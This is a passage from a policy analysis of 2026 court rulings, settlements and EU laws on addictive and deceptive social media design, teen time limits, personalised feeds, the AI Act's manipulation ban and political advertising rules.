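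A New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in March for 75,000 violations of state consumer law. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, of which $420 million would fund treatment (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026)). He wrote that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers (MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*). He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. He set no deadline for these changes, and Meta planned to appeal (PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

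However, he refused to order any change to the algorithms, so the order limits how long teenagers can use a system he considered harmful but doesn't change how it ranks posts. He called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought they would probably violate both Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech, as PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports. He also left infinite scroll and autoplay alone, partly because a change that applied only to Meta could put it at an unreasonable disadvantage to its competitors. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish 567 million fund*, he said that regulating features used across the industry was a job for legislators or the executive.

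The two sums came to $942 million, or about six days of Meta's 2025 profit of roughly $60 billion, and investors seemed unconcerned (AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026)). A court later ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about five months' profit, in the state's case over the Cambridge Analytica data. That case concerned false statements about privacy, so the state did not have to prove how a feed affects its users.

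### Meta's settlement with the states

In late August, days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas made a separate deal for over $1 billion, so some reports give the total as $18 billion (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The federal judge approved the agreement with the 29 states in her case on the day they filed it (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

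Under the terms listed in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), users under 18 get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined unless a parent agrees to more. By default, the apps block them between midnight and six, mute most notifications during school hours and hide the number of likes. These users can also turn off autoplay and switch to a feed that isn't personalised. Most of the terms last ten years.

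These rules are based on the view, shared by critics of the platforms, that people can use an app more than is good for them, and on the view that a parent can judge this better than a fourteen-year-old. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, objected that companies should make their products safe instead of relying on parents to police their children. Others noted that the settlement leaves infinite scroll in place (Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, but the public will see only summaries of the results.

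*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, makes the more basic criticism that teenagers get the non-personalised feed only if they or their parents choose it. EPIC considers this feed the most useful part of the deal for reducing compulsive use. The German electricity experiment shows how much the default could matter. EPIC also points out that Meta can keep collecting the data it uses to keep people on its apps.

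The states will receive about $5 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions and make matching payments. Meta says that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. That is a fair point, and an honest ticket seller whose competitors hide their fees faces a similar problem. But this condition also gives state officials a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors, whatever the merits of the case. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for it.

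TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, which gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's promises weaker than Meta's. She also objects to the use of private settlements, because they let governments obtain restrictions that the Constitution might not let them impose by law, and affected users have no chance to challenge those restrictions.

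### European findings on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to users' mental health. The European Commission, which enforces it, preliminarily found in February 2026 that TikTok's design broke this rule. It reached the same preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook in July, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*. The Commission thinks Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

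In November the Commission issued further findings that TikTok's "For You" feed could lead people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. It wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

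The Commission is in effect telling TikTok to rely more on what users say they want than on what their behavior suggests they want. The experiments on unwanted use give this some support, but the change might not close the rabbit holes. A girl with an eating disorder may sincerely say she wants more videos about losing weight. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from what Twitter users said they wanted was less angry and partisan than Twitter's own, but it also showed people fewer posts by their political opponents.

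None of these findings is final. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of annual worldwide turnover. In February, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine could be about $11 billion.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that such a fine would survive in court. Authorities may punish a company only for breaking a rule that was clear enough to follow, and the DSA doesn't mention infinite scroll or define addictive design. The Commission could have published guidelines first, as it did on protecting minors. The article therefore describes the findings as partly an opening offer, meant to get the companies to make changes voluntarily. The Commission's case against X took about seventeen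 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's addictive design would come in mid-2027 and one on Meta near the end of that year, before any appeals.

The DSA also requires platforms to assess risks themselves, and Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments. Platforms could argue that they had no way to know in 2024 that autoplay was illegal, since the law doesn't say which feature to change, but that excuse is weaker for a company that has already found a danger.

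### Personalised feeds for minors

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors feeds ranked using their past behaviour unless a parent consents.

| Rule | Default time limit for minors | Personalised feed for minors | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico order | 90 hours a month, or about 3 hours a day | Unchanged | New Mexico, Facebook and Instagram only |
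| Meta settlement | 2 hours a day | On, unless the teenager or a parent turns it off | States and territories that settled, Facebook and Instagram only |
| SB 976 | 1 hour a day of the feed | Off, unless a parent consents | California, all platforms the law covers |

Meta, Google and TikTok argue that choosing what to show people is a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to allow as protected expression, but left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila held that such a feed is "merely a mirror" of what users seem to like, and refused to block the law. In his example, a platform makes a value judgement when it bans posts promoting self-harm, but not when it recommends cat videos because its software predicts people will watch them (Stanciuc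 (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*).

Defenders of personalised feeds describe them in much the same way, and Davila used that description against them, but it isn't quite accurate. X's algorithm introduced people to activists they had never chosen to follow, and its weights count a reply as much as ten likes. People at the company chose those weights, much as an editor decides what makes a good front page. California can reply that weights chosen to hold attention don't express an opinion. It can also argue that the law applies to every personalised feed, whatever the posts say, and American courts are usually more lenient towards rules that don't single out a message.

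The companies' free-speech argument also weakens their defense under Section 230, which protects them from liability for other people's speech. If a feed is the company's own speech, that protection may not apply. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in 2024 when it let a mother sue TikTok for recommending a video of the "blackout challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it.

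Teenagers have a right to free expression too. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and rejected the idea that the state could require parental consent for their access to speech. A sixteen-year-old who is questioning her parents' religion may not want to ask their permission to see posts about it. Under SB 976 she can still search for such posts and follow whoever she likes, so the ban on personalisation restricts her less than a ban on the content would. The one-hour limit covers only her feed, so she can keep searching after it runs out.

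On 21 August, Davila again refused to suspend the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The companies took the dispute to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, where California was still defending the law in October (MediaPost's *California To Court*, 2026).

### Whether time limits protect children

Critics of these rules often argue that the evidence of harm is weak. Paying adults to use social media less had no detectable effect on their depression or anxiety. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* notes that young people who use social media in moderation report higher well-being than those who don't use it, though the two groups may differ in other ways. The Los Angeles verdict doesn't settle the matter, because the jury considered only one person's case.

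Supporters of the rules can reply that a teenager who loses an hour's sleep every night has been harmed even if she never becomes depressed, and that the companies hold most of the data and could run better trials. These are good answers, but evidence that people want help limiting their use supports offering them a tool more than imposing a limit on everyone under 18.

There is also little evidence that compulsory limits work. Internal documents made public in 2024 showed that TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers had cut their average daily use from 108.5 minutes to 107. Teenagers could get past that limit by entering a passcode, whereas getting past Meta's new limit requires a parent's permission. From 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and six, the same hours as Meta's night block. Jiyun Choi and colleagues reported in 2018 that the ban had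 made practically no difference to adolescents' internet use, and the country later repealed the law.

In 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined over seven billion hours of play and found no sign that heavy gaming had become less common afterwards. Their records didn't show players' ages, so adults' play could have masked a fall among children. Still, the results suggest that a limit does little if children can borrow an adult's account or move to another service.

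Meta's limits may also affect only a minority. Instagram's milestone for 2026 was 46 minutes a day for the average user, well below two hours, although teenagers may use it more. Because Florida stayed out of the settlement, researchers could test the limits' effects by comparing teenagers there with teenagers in Georgia and Alabama before and after the change, provided they recorded sleep and the use of every app. If Instagram use fell in Georgia but TikTok use rose by the same amount, Meta would have been right about its rivals.

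### Deceptive interfaces

Rules against dark patterns are easier for all sides to accept, because even someone who believes that purchases show what people want has reason to object to a page that tricks people into buying something else. The American case over Amazon Prime rested on an existing law about online subscriptions. In Europe, article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

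In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA. It found that X had broken article 25 by selling blue ticks, which had once shown that Twitter had checked who an account belonged to, without properly checking the buyers. Two months earlier, an Amsterdam court had ruled against Meta under the same article, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling, as the DSA requires, but switched back to the personalised feed when users reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to respect users' choice. The order protects a decision users have already made, so the court did not have to decide which feed was better for them.

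Article 25 has large gaps. It covers platforms but not ordinary online shops, and it leaves out practices that older consumer and data protection laws cover. Those laws prohibit some of the tricks that Mathur's software found, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end, but they don't deal with dark patterns in general.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to close these gaps. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban deceptive design by any business that sells to consumers online, with a list of prohibited patterns that the Commission could extend. In some cases affecting several countries, the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The proposal isn't law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to take positions. It would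 apply 12 months after entering into force.

The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, which would have addressed much of what Calo feared. The proposal bans profiling-based advertising only when the trader is reasonably certain that the person is a minor, or when the advertising uses sensitive data such as health records. A gambling company could still use spending records to find adults who can't stop gambling, unless another law prevented it.

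The proposal would also require an off switch for addictive features and ban loot boxes (random prizes in video games) for minors (Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that it still leaves too much to users. An off switch that people have to look for would do less than having autoplay off by default, which is what the Commission wants from Meta.

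The Commission estimates that the proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 per person in the EU. The estimate includes the value of lost time, so it depends on how much of their scrolling time people would rather have spent on something else. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question whether its text is clear and coherent enough to protect people.

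### Manipulation by AI

Since February 2025, article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. A separate clause bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The first ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Both bans also require that the distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. The preamble adds that ordinary, lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself. The Act therefore treats most commercial persuasion as harmless, a view that defenders and many sceptics share, and bans only the worst cases.

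A chatbot that steered people in financial trouble towards payday loans could be one of these, since it would exploit their economic situation and might leave them with ruinous debts. The app that sends notifications at 11.15 probably wouldn't be, because tiredness isn't on the list of weaknesses and a court might not consider lost sleep a significant harm. A chatbot that led a million people to overpay by €5 each would be harder to judge. Each person would lose little, but the Act also mentions harm to groups, and the group would lose €5 million.

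A lower threshold would cover more of this, but it would also threaten useful persuasion. A health app that frightens smokers with accurate pictures of lung disease also influences their behaviour, and its makers would need to know in advance that it was legal.

### Political advertising

An EU regulation that took full effect in October 2025 requires political advertisements to carry a label showing who paid for them, how much they cost and whether they were targeted. Campaigns can target people online only with data those people supplied themselves and explicitly agreed to let political advertisers use. They can't use any profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion.

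The labels are based on the assumption that voters can judge a message for themselves if they know where it came from. Limits on targeting make more sense if, as critics believe, messages matched to personal data are unusually powerful. Tappin's experiments suggest that this power is modest. But there are other reasons to restrict the data. For example, people may not want a party to know their religion, even if knowing it wouldn't help the party persuade them.

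Labels may do little for the person who reads them, as the sponsored-books experiment suggests. They may be more useful to opponents and journalists, who can answer a targeted message once they know about it.

The regulation was meant to make political advertisements more transparent, but it led two of the largest sellers to stop offering them in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop before the regulation applied, and Meta followed in July 2025, complaining of "unworkable requirements". Meta's decision also covered advertisements about social issues, so it affects charities as well as parties.

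Well-known parties may not lose much from restrictions on political advertising, since removing political ads from Americans' feeds in 2020 had no detectable effect on what people knew or whether they voted. New parties and local candidates could lose more, because advertising seems to work best for candidates voters barely know. Erika Franklin Fowler and colleagues reported in 2021 that a much wider range of American candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, which many of them couldn't afford.

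Politicians can still post for free, but how many people see those posts depends on the feed's ranking. A candidate who can no longer pay to show voters a dull post about bus routes has more reason to write one that makes people angry enough to reply.
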